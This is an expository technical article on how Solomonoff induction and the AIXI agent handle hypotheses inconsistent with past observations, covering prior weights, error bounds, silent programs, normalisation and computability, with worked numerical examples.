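# How universal agents handle hypotheses inconsistent with past observations

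## What it means for a hypothesis to be inconsistent with the past

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction in which every computer program counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A predictor that follows the theory gives each program a starting weight, larger for shorter programs, and drops a program once its output disagrees with the data. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extends the theory to an agent that acts as well as predicts. It remains the standard starting point for mathematical work on general-purpose agents. No computer could run either exactly, because both involve sums over infinitely many programs. People study them as ideals, to find out what perfect learning from experience would look like.

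The rule "drop whatever disagrees with the data" doesn't settle two cases. First, some programs never print a wrong symbol but stop printing. Second, an agent has to consider policies, the rules by which it might act, and most of these would have led to different actions from the ones it took.

### Agent, environment and history

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In the chess example from Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over some number of future steps, called its horizon, in an environment it does not know.

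Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as programs running on two machines that share a pair of tapes. The policy p writes an action on one tape. The environment program q reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, p reads the percept, and the next cycle begins. Each machine also has a private work tape, so the agent can learn about q only through the percepts. If both programs are deterministic, the pair (p, q) determines the entire history.

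A percept may depend on everything up to and including the current action, but not on later actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls such environments "chronological".

An environment program turns actions into percepts, while a policy is a program that turns a history into the next action.

### Program length and prior weight

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if its input begins with a description of that computer. Everyday programming languages have this property. For example, a programmer can write an interpreter in Python for any other programming language. The machine in Solomonoff's theory reads a program as a string of bits from left to right and writes its output in order, without erasing anything. The output can be finite or infinite.

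A program q of length ℓ(q) bits has prior weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain this weight in two ways. It is the probability of writing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. It is also the fraction of all bit strings of some large length L that begin with the program, since 2^(L−ℓ(q)) of the 2^L strings do, and the bits after the program are padding that makes no difference. The preference for short programs therefore follows from treating all strings of length L as equally likely.

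For the weights to behave like probabilities, they must add up to at most 1. Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, guarantees this if no program is the beginning of another program. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) rely on this result in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*.

The Solomonoff prior M of a string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), over all q whose output begins with x.

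The predicted probability that symbol b comes next after x is M(xb)/M(x). For an agent, the universal mixture ξ takes the place of M. It sums the weights of the programs that print e_1 … e_t when they receive a_1 … a_t as input.

The weights depend on which universal machine one picks. If running another machine's programs requires an interpreter of c bits, each of those programs becomes c bits longer and its weight is multiplied by 2^−c, regardless of the data. This reduction can be large in practice, but it only affects how much weight the remaining hypotheses have, not which hypotheses past observations have contradicted.

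Deterministic programs can also represent a world with chance in it. For a fair coin, the universal machine has programs that copy the rest of their input to the output, each made of c bits of instruction followed by the symbols themselves. There is one such program for each string of n symbols, with weight 2^−(c+n). Together they act like a single hypothesis, "this is a fair coin", with weight 2^−c, and each new symbol eliminates half of the remaining programs. More generally, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the sum over deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over all the probabilistic hypotheses that a machine can approximate from below. The literature can therefore describe programs as simply right or wrong about the past and still cover random environments.

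### An example with three programs

Suppose that only three programs exist, of 2, 3 and 4 bits. One prints zeros forever, one repeats 01 forever, and one prints 00 and then ones forever.

| Output | Prior weight | Share after seeing 0 | Share after seeing 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000… | 1/4 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| 010101… | 1/8 | 2/7 | none |
| 001111… | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/5 |

The first symbol is 0. All three programs printed a 0, so all three are consistent with it, and their total weight is 7/16. Two of them, the all-zeros program and the one that switches to ones, print another 0 next, and their weights add up to 5/16. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 5/16 divided by 7/16, which is 5/7.

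A second 0 arrives. The alternating program printed a 1 in that position, which rules it out. The remaining weight is 5/16, including 4/16 for the all-zeros program, and the next symbol is 0 with probability 4/5.

The all-zeros program outweighs the switching program by four to one at every stage. Dropping the alternating program changed the shares of the other two but not their ratio. Sunehag and Hutter derive this behaviour from a principle they call time consistency, under which an observation should not change the agent's preferences among predictions it does not rule out. Ordinary conditional probability follows from this principle.

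Solomonoff's predictor combines Occam's razor with Epicurus's teaching that one should keep every theory that agrees with the observations. In the example, a strict user of Occam's razor would keep only the shortest surviving program and predict 0 with certainty both times. If the third symbol turns out to be a 1, the strict user has no hypothesis left, while the mixture had already assigned that outcome a probability of 1/5.

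If the first symbol had been a 1, all three programs would have failed, and the formula would have divided zero by zero. This never happens in the full theory, because every finite string has some program that prints it, if only one that contains the whole string. Such programs tend to be long, so they start with very little weight.

### Three kinds of misfit

The alternating program is the simplest case of inconsistency, because it predicted something other than what was observed. For an agent, the test also depends on the agent's actions. An environment program is consistent if, given the actions the agent took, it prints exactly the percepts the agent received. One wrong percept rules it out permanently. Hutter describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that have become inconsistent with the history.

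Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a hypothesis, which is a program, must print the observer's own observations, so it must describe both the universe and the observer's place in it. A program that gets the physics right but prints the view from another planet is inconsistent with past observations, just like a program that gets the physics wrong.

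The standard is also lax in one respect, because it covers only the actions that the agent tried. Suppose an agent with two buttons has pressed the left one ten times and received no reward. One environment program gives a reward of 1 for the right button and 0 for the left, while another gives 0 for both. Both programs fit the history perfectly, so their relative weight is the same as it was at the start.

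Silent programs are harder to classify as consistent or inconsistent with past observations. A silent program has printed all the right symbols so far but prints nothing more, either because it has halted or because it computes forever without writing anything. Environment programs can also go silent after responding to some number of actions.

We can add a fourth program to the example, also with weight 1/16, that prints 00 and then nothing more. After 00 it is still consistent with the observations, so its weight still counts, and the total surviving weight is 6/16. The next symbol is 0 with probability 4/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, which add up to only 5/6. The other 1/6 belongs to the fourth program, which prints no third symbol. That program is eliminated only if a third symbol arrives, because its output then no longer begins with the observed symbols.

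Hypotheses that stop predicting cannot be excluded in advance, because no algorithm can separate them from the hypotheses that always go on predicting (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). Wyeth and Hutter give two readings of the missing probability. It may be a real chance that the sequence ends, which some researchers interpret as death for an agent, or it may be ignorance, because the hypothesis has run out of predictions. An agent has to choose between these readings because it must decide what a history that stops is worth, though the difference may seem academic for a pure predictor.

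A policy is consistent with the history if it would have taken exactly the actions that the agent took, given the percepts that the agent received. In the two-button case, "always press right" is inconsistent from the first step on. The history has not shown this policy to be false, because a policy contains no claim about what the world will do. The inconsistency means only that the agent did not follow the policy, which may still be a good one.

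The mathematics reflects this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a history as a product of two factors. With p for the policy and q for the environment, either of which may now involve chance, it is

P(h) = p(a_1 … a_t ‖ e_1 … e_(t−1)) × q(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t).

The probability P(h) of a history h under an environment q is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the policy picks these actions if the percepts arrive as they did. The second is the probability that the environment returns these percepts if the actions come in as they did. To update its weights over environments by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior weight by P(h) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The policy factor is the same for every q, so it cancels, and the agent's actions affect its beliefs about the environment only through the environment's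 responses.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the same rule one step at a time. The weight of q is multiplied by the ratio

q(e_t | h, a_t) / ξ(e_t | h, a_t),

where h is the history before step t. If q gave the percept twice the probability that the mixture gave it, the weight of q doubles. If q ruled the percept out, the weight drops to zero. Policies do not appear anywhere in the rule.

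The cancellation depends on the agent treating its actions as inputs that need no explanation. Some recent designs have the agent predict its own actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that in these designs, hypotheses gain weight if they favoured the actions the agent took. A claim about how the agent will behave is then a prediction that can turn out wrong.

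Nothing has refuted an unfollowed policy, but there are arguments both for and against the agent continuing to consider it. A policy that would have acted differently at step 3 may still prescribe the best available action at step 11. But Hutter notes that a policy need not take the agent's past actions as input, because it can work them out from the percepts by applying its own rule repeatedly. For an inconsistent policy, this reconstruction produces the wrong actions. At step 11, "Always press right" would have a record of ten presses that never happened, and a more elaborate inconsistent policy might base its next action on such a record.

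The theory must establish when an agent may discard hypotheses inconsistent with the past, when it must keep them, and what can then be proved about its performance. The answer looks easy for refuted environment programs, since a deterministic program that has printed one wrong percept cannot be the true environment. Silent programs are harder to handle because the agent cannot identify them beforehand. For policies, the answer depends largely on how the agent searches. If it can search every possible course of action from the present moment, it loses nothing by ignoring policies made for a different past. But if it has to choose from a limited set of ready-made policies, it may discard the best one because that policy disagrees with the past.

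## 1964 to 1978: Solomonoff induction discards refuted programs

Solomonoff's predictor receives a sequence of symbols, which we can take to be bits, and gives a probability for the next one. It does not influence which symbols arrive. The predictor loses nothing by dropping a deterministic program that gets a bit wrong. It is less obvious how soon the surviving programs predict well, or how the rule can work when the data are noisy. Solomonoff defined the predictor in 1964 and in 1978 published a proof that its probabilities converge to the true ones.

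### The prior M and conditioning

The machine that defines M is called a monotone Turing machine. It never erases its output, so reading more input can only lengthen what it has printed.

M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when fair coin flips determine each bit of its infinite input tape. The sum of program weights that defines M(x) equals this probability only if it counts each tape once. If a 4-bit program prints x, so does every longer string that starts with those 4 bits, and adding the weights of the longer strings would count the same tapes again. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore restrict the sum to minimal programs, which no longer print x if any bits are removed from the end.

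The prediction rule for a single symbol also covers a longer continuation y:

M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x).

A tape that printed anything other than x contributes to neither quantity. Each surviving program q has the share 2^−ℓ(q) / M(x). M(x) cancels from the ratio between two survivors' shares, so the ratio in the three-program example stayed at four to one. Since M(x) cannot grow as x gets longer, the share of a program that keeps surviving never falls.

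### Why the ratios should stay the same

Sunehag and Hutter rule out a reasoner that drops refuted programs but also changes the relative weights of the others. They do this by setting requirements for how a forecaster behaves, without first assuming that it has probabilities.

Sunehag and Hutter's forecaster predicts a string of future bits and receives a reward that depends on its forecast and on what happens. They first require that if it accepts two bets, it must also accept both together, and that it must accept any bet that cannot lose. From a few rules like these, they prove that the forecaster behaves as if it had probabilities and maximised its expected reward.

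Suppose the forecaster is asked for three bits and names 011, and the first bit turns out to be 0. If the rewards for strings beginning with 0 have not changed, time consistency requires it to name 11 for the remaining two bits.

A forecaster that changed the ratio between the probabilities of two surviving strings would break this rule. Suppose it considers string A four times as likely as string B, but only twice as likely after observing a bit that fits both. If it receives a reward of 1 for correctly naming A and 3 for correctly naming B, it names A at first, since 4 × 1 is more than 1 × 3, and B afterwards, since 2 × 1 is less than 1 × 3. It reverses its decision even though the observation was equally compatible with both strings. For any other change of ratio, a suitable pair of rewards would produce a similar reversal. The surviving strings must therefore keep their ratios, so their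 probabilities can only be rescaled by a common factor, which gives the formula M(xy)/M(x).

The argument does not justify the initial weights. To justify them, Sunehag and Hutter need a separate principle of indifference, which treats input strings of equal length alike.

### At most one error per bit of the true program

Suppose that a deterministic program of 20 bits produces the data, and that the predictor must commit itself to a guess each time. It adds up the weight of the survivors that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next, and guesses the heavier bit. Its total number of errors, over an infinite sequence, is at most 20. The proof is short:

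1. At the start, all the tapes together have weight 1.
2. If a guess is wrong, the only tapes that survive are those that printed the lighter bit. They hold at most half of the weight that was there before.
3. If a guess is right, some tapes may drop out, and the surviving weight does not rise.
4. After k errors, the surviving weight is therefore at most 2^−k.
5. The tapes that begin with the true program have weight 2^−20 and always survive. So 2^−20 cannot exceed 2^−k, and k is at most 20.

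The predictor does not need to be given the true program or its length. If several programs print the same sequence, the bound follows from the shortest. Silent programs do not weaken the bound, since eliminating them only speeds up the loss of weight.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a version for the predicted probabilities themselves. If a is the probability that M assigned to the bit that arrived, then 1 − a is at most −ln a. Adding up −ln a over the first n bits gives −ln M(x), where x is the string of those n bits. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, M(x) never drops below 2^−20, so the sum is at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. The sum of 1 − a has the same bound however long the sequence runs, so M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1.

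M also comes to predict long stretches with probability close to 1. M(x) keeps falling as x grows, but it cannot fall below 2^−20, so it levels off. M's probability for the whole stretch between two late points is the ratio of the later value of M(x) to the earlier one, which is then close to 1.

No other method could do much better in general. About one million sequences open with 20 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros. On average across these sequences, any method gets 10 of the 20 opening bits wrong. Each sequence has a program of about 20 bits plus some overhead, so errors proportional to program length are unavoidable for most sources, as Hutter also notes.

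The proof depends on the predictor's guesses having no effect on the sequence, so a wrong guess only adds one error. Hutter points out that no such bound can hold for every environment once an agent's actions affect what it sees.

### Noise as a bundle of programs

Real data are noisy, and noise seems to refute every program worth keeping. If coin flips produce the bits, any short program will soon print a wrong one. One of the copying programs described earlier always matches the n flips so far, but it is c + n bits long, where c is the length of the copy instruction. The error bound from the halving proof is then c + n for n predictions, so it gives no guarantee.

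A probabilistic hypothesis, by contrast, gives each outcome a probability instead of predicting exactly which one will occur. Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. For example, compare "this coin is fair" with "this coin lands heads three times in four". Each head multiplies the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5, so either hypothesis can lose relative weight and later regain it. A hypothesis's weight falls to zero only if an outcome occurs to which it gave probability zero.

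M contains only deterministic programs, but together they reproduce how Bayes' rule halves the weight of a fair-coin hypothesis after each flip. Each copying program contains a table of outcomes, and each flip eliminates half of the remaining tables. If the copy instruction is 10 bits long, the tables start with a combined weight of 2^−10.

Now add a rival, a 15-bit program that prints ones forever, and suppose that only ones arrive.

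| Ones seen so far | Weight of the coin-flip tables | Weight of "all ones" | Odds, coin to "all ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^−10 | 2^−15 | 32 to 1 |
| 5 | 2^−15 | 2^−15 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2^−20 | 2^−15 | 1 to 32 |

If the eleventh bit is a 0, the all-ones program is permanently eliminated. The bundle of tables remains, with its weight reduced to 2^−21, because some table always matches the flips. Biased coins work similarly. A program can read two input bits for each flip and print tails only if both are 0. Each head then leaves three quarters of the remaining tables, and each tail leaves one quarter.

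Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, removed the constant factor from the older comparison between deterministic programs and probabilistic hypotheses. They proved that the two constructions give exactly the same set of priors. One direction only requires sorting the sum. Each program for the universal machine consists of a code for some machine T_i, followed by the input for T_i. Grouping the programs by code gives

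M(x) = Σ_i 2^−(length of the code for T_i) × λ_i(x),

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i prints x when its input is random. A known theorem says that these λ_i include every lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning every assignment of probabilities that a program can approximate from below. M is therefore a weighted mixture of all of them.

For the other direction, Wood and colleagues start from any such mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below. They write each weight as a sum of powers of one half and give the machine T_i one code of matching length for each power. The result is a universal machine whose M equals the mixture on every non-empty string. We can therefore describe the same predictor as discarding wrong tables or as reweighting hypotheses about chance. No data could distinguish the two descriptions, because the predictions are identical.

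### The 1978 bound

With noisy data, the best a predictor can do is to give the right probabilities. Let μ be the true source, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, which is known as the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. A fair coin has a small K(μ), although a long record of its flips has no short description. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for every computable μ,

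Σ_t E[ (M(0 | x_<t) − μ(0 | x_<t))² ] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant.

x_<t is the bits before step t, and E is the average over sequences drawn from μ. The sum runs over infinitely many steps. Because of silent programs, M's probabilities for the two possible next bits total less than 1, so Solomonoff first rescaled them to add up to 1.

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives the bound much like the halving proof. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) times μ(x), up to a constant factor. So ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum of one term for each bit. The average of each term under μ is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is never negative. The squared difference between the predictions at each step is at most half the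 relative entropy at that step, so summing over the steps gives the bound.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 34.7, ignoring the constant. A difference of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average M is that far off at no more than about 3,470 steps. Since the sum is finite, the difference also tends to zero with probability 1. The proof assumes that the source never stops, a condition that *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes explicit.

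Good probabilities do not automatically mean few errors. Suppose that someone who knows μ errs at step t with probability about 1/t², while a user of M errs with probability about 1/t. The squared differences add up to something finite, so the 1978 bound permits this, yet the first person makes finitely many errors on average and the second infinitely many. Hutter closed this gap. If both always guess the likelier bit, and the person who knows μ makes E errors on average, then the user of M makes fewer than

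E + H + √(4EH + H²)

errors, where H is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. If E is finite, the total is finite, and if E is large, the excess grows only like its square root.

Hutter illustrates this with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black and two white faces and the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. The player pays $3 a round and gets $5 back for naming the right colour. Someone who knows the rule and names the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and earns about 33 cents a round. A player who instead names the colour M makes likelier should be ahead after at most about 230 rounds for each bit of K(μ), again ignoring the constant. Each throw gives little information about the rule, so the player learns slowly, through many small changes of weight. No throw is ever inconsistent with the dealer's true rule.

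### Whether the hypotheses can run out

A single symbol could refute all three programs on the list, and a longer finite list only postpones the problem. With 1,000 deterministic programs, at least 24 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings would refute every program on the list.

Some program always remains consistent with the data, because for any string there is a program that contains it and copies it to the output. The total weight of the remaining programs, M(x), is therefore at least 2^−(c+n) for every string x of n bits. The bound also covers x followed by a 0 and x followed by a 1, each with n+1 bits, so M never gives either possible next bit probability zero.

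A finite list that includes a fair coin never becomes empty either, since a fair coin can produce any sequence, but the list may still lack the true hypothesis. Hutter's 2007 paper shows how easily this happens, even with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose we want to know whether all ravens are black, and we treat every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After we see n black ravens, the probability that the next k are also black is (n+1)/(n+k+1). After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next 1,000 are all black is only about one half. The probability that every future raven is black is zero, however many we have seen. The hypothesis that all ravens are black had zero weight before we saw any ravens, because it is a single value on a continuous scale, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight from zero. M includes a short program that prints "black" forever, and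 this program's share of the total weight grows with each black raven.

Scientists often face a related difficulty when they think of a theory after seeing the evidence. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A Bayesian with a limited list of hypotheses would have to add general relativity afterwards and invent a prior weight for it. A universal class includes the theory from the beginning, with a weight set by its length. A theory built by writing the evidence into it is correspondingly long, so it gains no unfair advantage.

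Some sources lie outside even this class, such as a coin whose probability of heads no program can compute. No hypothesis in the mixture is then exactly right. Hutter shows that M still predicts the coin well, because it does as well as any computable mixture of hypotheses, up to a constant that depends on the length of the program for that mixture. One such mixture covers all possible biases, and its total relative entropy from the true source grows only like half the natural logarithm of the number of flips. The error per flip therefore tends to zero.

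### The choice of machine

These bounds count program lengths on one universal machine. On a machine that needs an interpreter of c bits, the guarantee for the 20-bit program becomes 20 + c errors. The extra c errors make no difference over an infinite future, but they can matter a great deal in the first few hundred predictions. Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

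Even a one-bit interpreter can distort predictions. Someone could build a universal machine that reads the first bit of its input and, if it is a 1, runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. If the first bit is a 0, the machine prints a million zeros and then ones forever. Every ordinary program is only one bit longer on this machine, but the strange sequence now has half of the total weight. After a million zeros, the predictor gives more than even odds to a 1. If the true sequence is all zeros, the predictor makes one error there and the strange program is discarded. The bound on total errors rises by only one, but the machine's builder chose when that error would happen.

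Ordinary machines produce milder versions of this. For any number n, there is a program that prints n ones and then a zero, and its length is about K(n), the length of the shortest description of n. Until it prints the zero, the program is consistent with an endless run of ones. Hutter proves that after n ones, M assigns a probability of about 2^−K(n) to the next bit being 0, up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it is higher when n has a short description. M therefore gives a zero a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after a nearby number of ones with no pattern. The sum of these probabilities over all n stays below a fixed constant, but that doesn't guarantee that the probability is small at any particular step.

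Background knowledge makes predictions depend less on which reasonable machine one chooses. Hutter suggests putting what we already know, ideally all of science, before the new data and predicting how the combined string continues. Programs that survive until the new data begin must already fit that knowledge.

A later bound accounts for what the predictor has already learned. After n symbols x, the expected error still to come is at most about (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest description of μ given x. Suppose every symbol is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound only guarantees fewer than about a million errors. After the first picture, the rest of the sequence has a very short description, "the same again", so the bound on the remaining errors drops to a small constant.

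## 1967 to 2015: programs that never produce the next symbol

A program that never produces the next symbol predicts nothing, but it keeps its weight until that symbol arrives. Such programs can't all be removed at the start because no algorithm can identify them all.

A program can print 00, then test the even numbers from 4 upwards and print a 1 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It prints nothing after 00 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program will print another symbol would settle this conjecture and every other one that a search could refute.

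Alan Turing's 1936 argument about halting rules out such an algorithm. Suppose a checker could correctly report whether any given program will ever print a symbol. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, prints a 0 if the report is "silent", and loops forever without printing anything if the report is "not silent". The checker would be wrong about this program in both cases.

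Running a program can show that it prints a next symbol, but not that it never will. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print something at the next step.

### Approaching M from below

The same one-sidedness affects the Solomonoff prior M. To approximate M(x), we can run all programs in parallel, giving each one more and more steps, and add 2^−ℓ(q) whenever a program q has finished printing x. The total never falls and comes as close to M(x) as we like, so M is lower semicomputable. But we never know how close the total is, because programs that have not yet printed x may still do so.

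The fourth program added to the three-program example has weight 1/16, prints 00 and then loops. Someone who runs all four programs soon finds a weight of 4/16 for 000 and 1/16 for 001. As far as they can tell, the fourth program might still add its 1/16 to either. It never will, so M(000) is exactly 4/16, but they cannot establish this by running the program, however long they wait.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that M is not computable. If it were, a program could compute M's probabilities at each step and print a bit to which M gave at most one half. M(x) would then at least halve with every bit and tend to zero. But this program has some fixed length ℓ, so M(x) cannot fall below 2^−ℓ on the sequence it prints. The same construction works against any computable predictor, so no computable predictor can match M's guarantees.

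Because of silent programs, M obeys a weaker rule than ordinary probability. For every string x,

M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1).

An assignment that obeys this rule and gives the empty string at most 1 is a semimeasure. If the two sides are always equal and the empty string gets exactly 1, the assignment is an ordinary probability measure. The semimeasure loss at x is the difference between the two sides divided by M(x). This loss is never zero for M, because for every x some program prints x and then loops forever without printing another symbol.

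Zvonkin and Levin introduced the universal semimeasure in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970). Letting the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to less than that of x makes it possible to list all the hypotheses. A machine can go through every program that outputs rising lower bounds and ignore any increase that would make x0 and x1 together more probable than x. This yields every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The machine could not enforce equality this way, because when the bounds for x0 and x1 add up to too little, it cannot determine whether they will still rise.

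We also could not list just the computable probability measures. A weighted average of such a list would be a computable predictor that did well on every computable sequence, and we have just seen that no such predictor exists. By contrast, M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, as Hutter (2003) notes in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*. This means that for each such semimeasure ν, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) is at least c·ν(x) for every x.

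### Three treatments of the missing probability

The simplest treatment leaves the gap in place, which does limited harm to prediction. For a 20-bit true program, the earlier bound limits the total probability that M fails to give to the correct bits to about 13.9 over the whole infinite sequence. That total includes the semimeasure losses, so they are subject to the same limit.

Another treatment, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

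M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Normalising keeps the ratio between the two predictions. It also never makes a string less probable than it was under M, since at each step it divides by M(x0) + M(x1), which is at most M(x). The domination inequality therefore still holds with the same constant, and so does Solomonoff's 1978 bound. Leike and Hutter conclude that the normalised prior predicts just as well as M.

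The measure mixture counts only programs with infinite output. Its definition doesn't require anyone to identify them:

M̄(x) = limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n.

A program that stops after k symbols contributes nothing once xy is longer than k, so the limit excludes it. M̄ gives the empty string a value less than 1, but multiplying by a single constant corrects this for all strings. In the example, the three programs with infinite output have a total weight of 7/16, so the constant is 16/7.

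| Treatment | 0 after 0 | 1 after 0 | 0 after 00 | 1 after 00 | Missing after 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gap (M) | 6/8 | 2/8 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Rescale at each step | 6/8 | 2/8 | 4/5 | 1/5 | none |
| Infinite output only | 5/7 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/5 | none |

Rescaling makes no difference after the first 0, because all four programs still have a symbol to print. The fourth program predicts a second 0, which raises the probability of a 0 from 5/7 to 6/8. After 00, that program predicts nothing, and rescaling gives the same answer as the measure mixture.

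The two treatments still assign different probabilities to whole sequences. Before any data arrive, rescaling gives the all-zeros sequence a probability of 6/8 × 4/5 = 3/5 and the alternating sequence 1/4, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The measure mixture gives them 4/7 and 2/7, which keeps the 2 to 1 ratio of their programs' weights. Rescaling in effect divides the silent program's weight among the sequences that begin with 00, because its output matched theirs until it stopped.

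The measure mixture looks like the cleanest choice for someone who is sure the data will never end. It gives no weight to programs that cannot be right, and it also satisfies the 1978 bound, since taking the limit preserves M's domination of every computable measure. If the data may end, the missing probability could be a real forecast of that ending, and it would then also affect how much future reward an agent should expect.

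### How hard each version is to compute

None of these priors is computable, but some are further from computable than others. Leike and Hutter place each one in the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. They argue that a useful ideal should be at least limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually come as close as we like to the right value, though we can't tell when they have. *On the Computability of AIXI* likens this to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Problems above that level require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

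| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of what comes next, given the past |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Normalised M | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture | Not limit computable; approachable from above with a halting oracle | Not limit computable; becomes so with a halting oracle |
| Normalised measure mixture | Not limit computable; becomes so with a halting oracle | Not limit computable; becomes so with a halting oracle |

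Leike and Hutter prove that no entry belongs at an easier level, although for the two measure mixtures they prove this only for particular universal machines.

Conditional probabilities are harder to estimate than M itself because each is a quotient of two numbers whose estimates rise over time. Suppose the all-zeros program is the first to print 000. The estimate of M(000)/M(00) is then 1. It drops to 4/5 when the looping program prints 00, and to 4/6 when the switching program prints 00. If some slow program later printed 000, the estimate would rise again. The estimate converges, but not steadily from above or below.

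Leike and Hutter's proof that conditional M is not lower semicomputable also shows a weakness of M as a predictor. They use a sequence from earlier work in which every bit at an even position repeats the bit before it, yet M's probability for the repeated bit does not tend to 1. No program computes the whole sequence, so the 1978 bound does not apply. If M's conditional probabilities were lower semicomputable, one could combine M's predictions for the odd positions with certainty about the repeated bits. The result would be a lower semicomputable semimeasure that outperformed M on this sequence by an ever-growing factor, which is impossible because M dominates all such semimeasures.

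Normalisation remains limit computable because it does not require determining whether a program will ever print the next symbol. It compares the total weight of the programs that have printed 0 next with that of the programs that have printed 1 next, and a program that never prints a next symbol adds to neither total.

The measure mixture has to determine whether a program's output is infinite, and the proof that the mixture is not limit computable uses this fact. Number all programs, and let p_n be a program that prints n+1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time program number n prints a symbol. The output of p_n is infinite exactly if program n prints infinitely many symbols. No algorithm can determine this for every n, even if it can revise each answer finitely many times.

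Leike and Hutter then build a universal machine on which p_n has a code of n+2 bits. All the machine's other programs come in pairs of equal length, whose outputs are the same with zeros and ones swapped. They compare the measure mixture's value for n+1 ones followed by a zero with its value for n+1 zeros followed by a one. The paired programs contribute equally to both values, so the difference is 2^−(n+2) if the output of p_n is infinite, and zero otherwise. If the measure mixture were limit computable, guesses about this difference would eventually settle on the right value, which would answer the question about program n.

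So the most natural way to exclude silent programs gives a prior that an ordinary computer cannot even approximate. Rescaling avoids this problem, and its prediction guarantees are no worse.

### Belief in a general law

The choice between M and its normalised version also affects belief in general laws. Nicod's criterion holds that seeing a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, tested Solomonoff induction against it. Each observation is a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. Belief that all ravens are black is the share of the surviving weight held by programs that never print a non-black raven, so programs that go silent without having printed one count as supporting the law.

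Suppose that the law is true and the surviving weight divides as follows just before the next observation:

| Programs | Share of surviving weight |
|---|---|
| Right about the next symbol, fit the law | 70% |
| Right about the next symbol, print a non-black raven later | 7% |
| Wrong about the next symbol, fit the law | 1% |
| Wrong about the next symbol, print a non-black raven later | 1% |
| Silent | 21% |

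Belief in the law starts at 70 + 1 + 21 = 92%. The next symbol eliminates the last three groups, and belief falls to 70/77, or 90.9%, even though the symbol agrees with the law. Without the silent programs, belief would have risen from 71/79, or 89.9%, to the same 90.9%. In general, belief falls if the odds on the law are higher among the eliminated programs than among the survivors. Here they are 22 to 1 among the eliminated programs and 10 to 1 among the survivors.

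Leike and Hutter prove that with M, such drops happen infinitely often on every computable sequence that obeys the law. A program that prints its first wrong symbol at step t has to contain a description of t, which for most t takes about log₂ t bits, but a program can stop printing at step t without containing one. For example, suppose a program prints the true sequence up to step 2^1000, a number with a very short description. Before each further symbol, it searches for a description of the current step number that is shorter than about 1,000 bits, and prints the symbol only if it finds one. Some step between 2^1000 and 2^1002 has no such description, so at that step the search never ends and the program prints nothing more.

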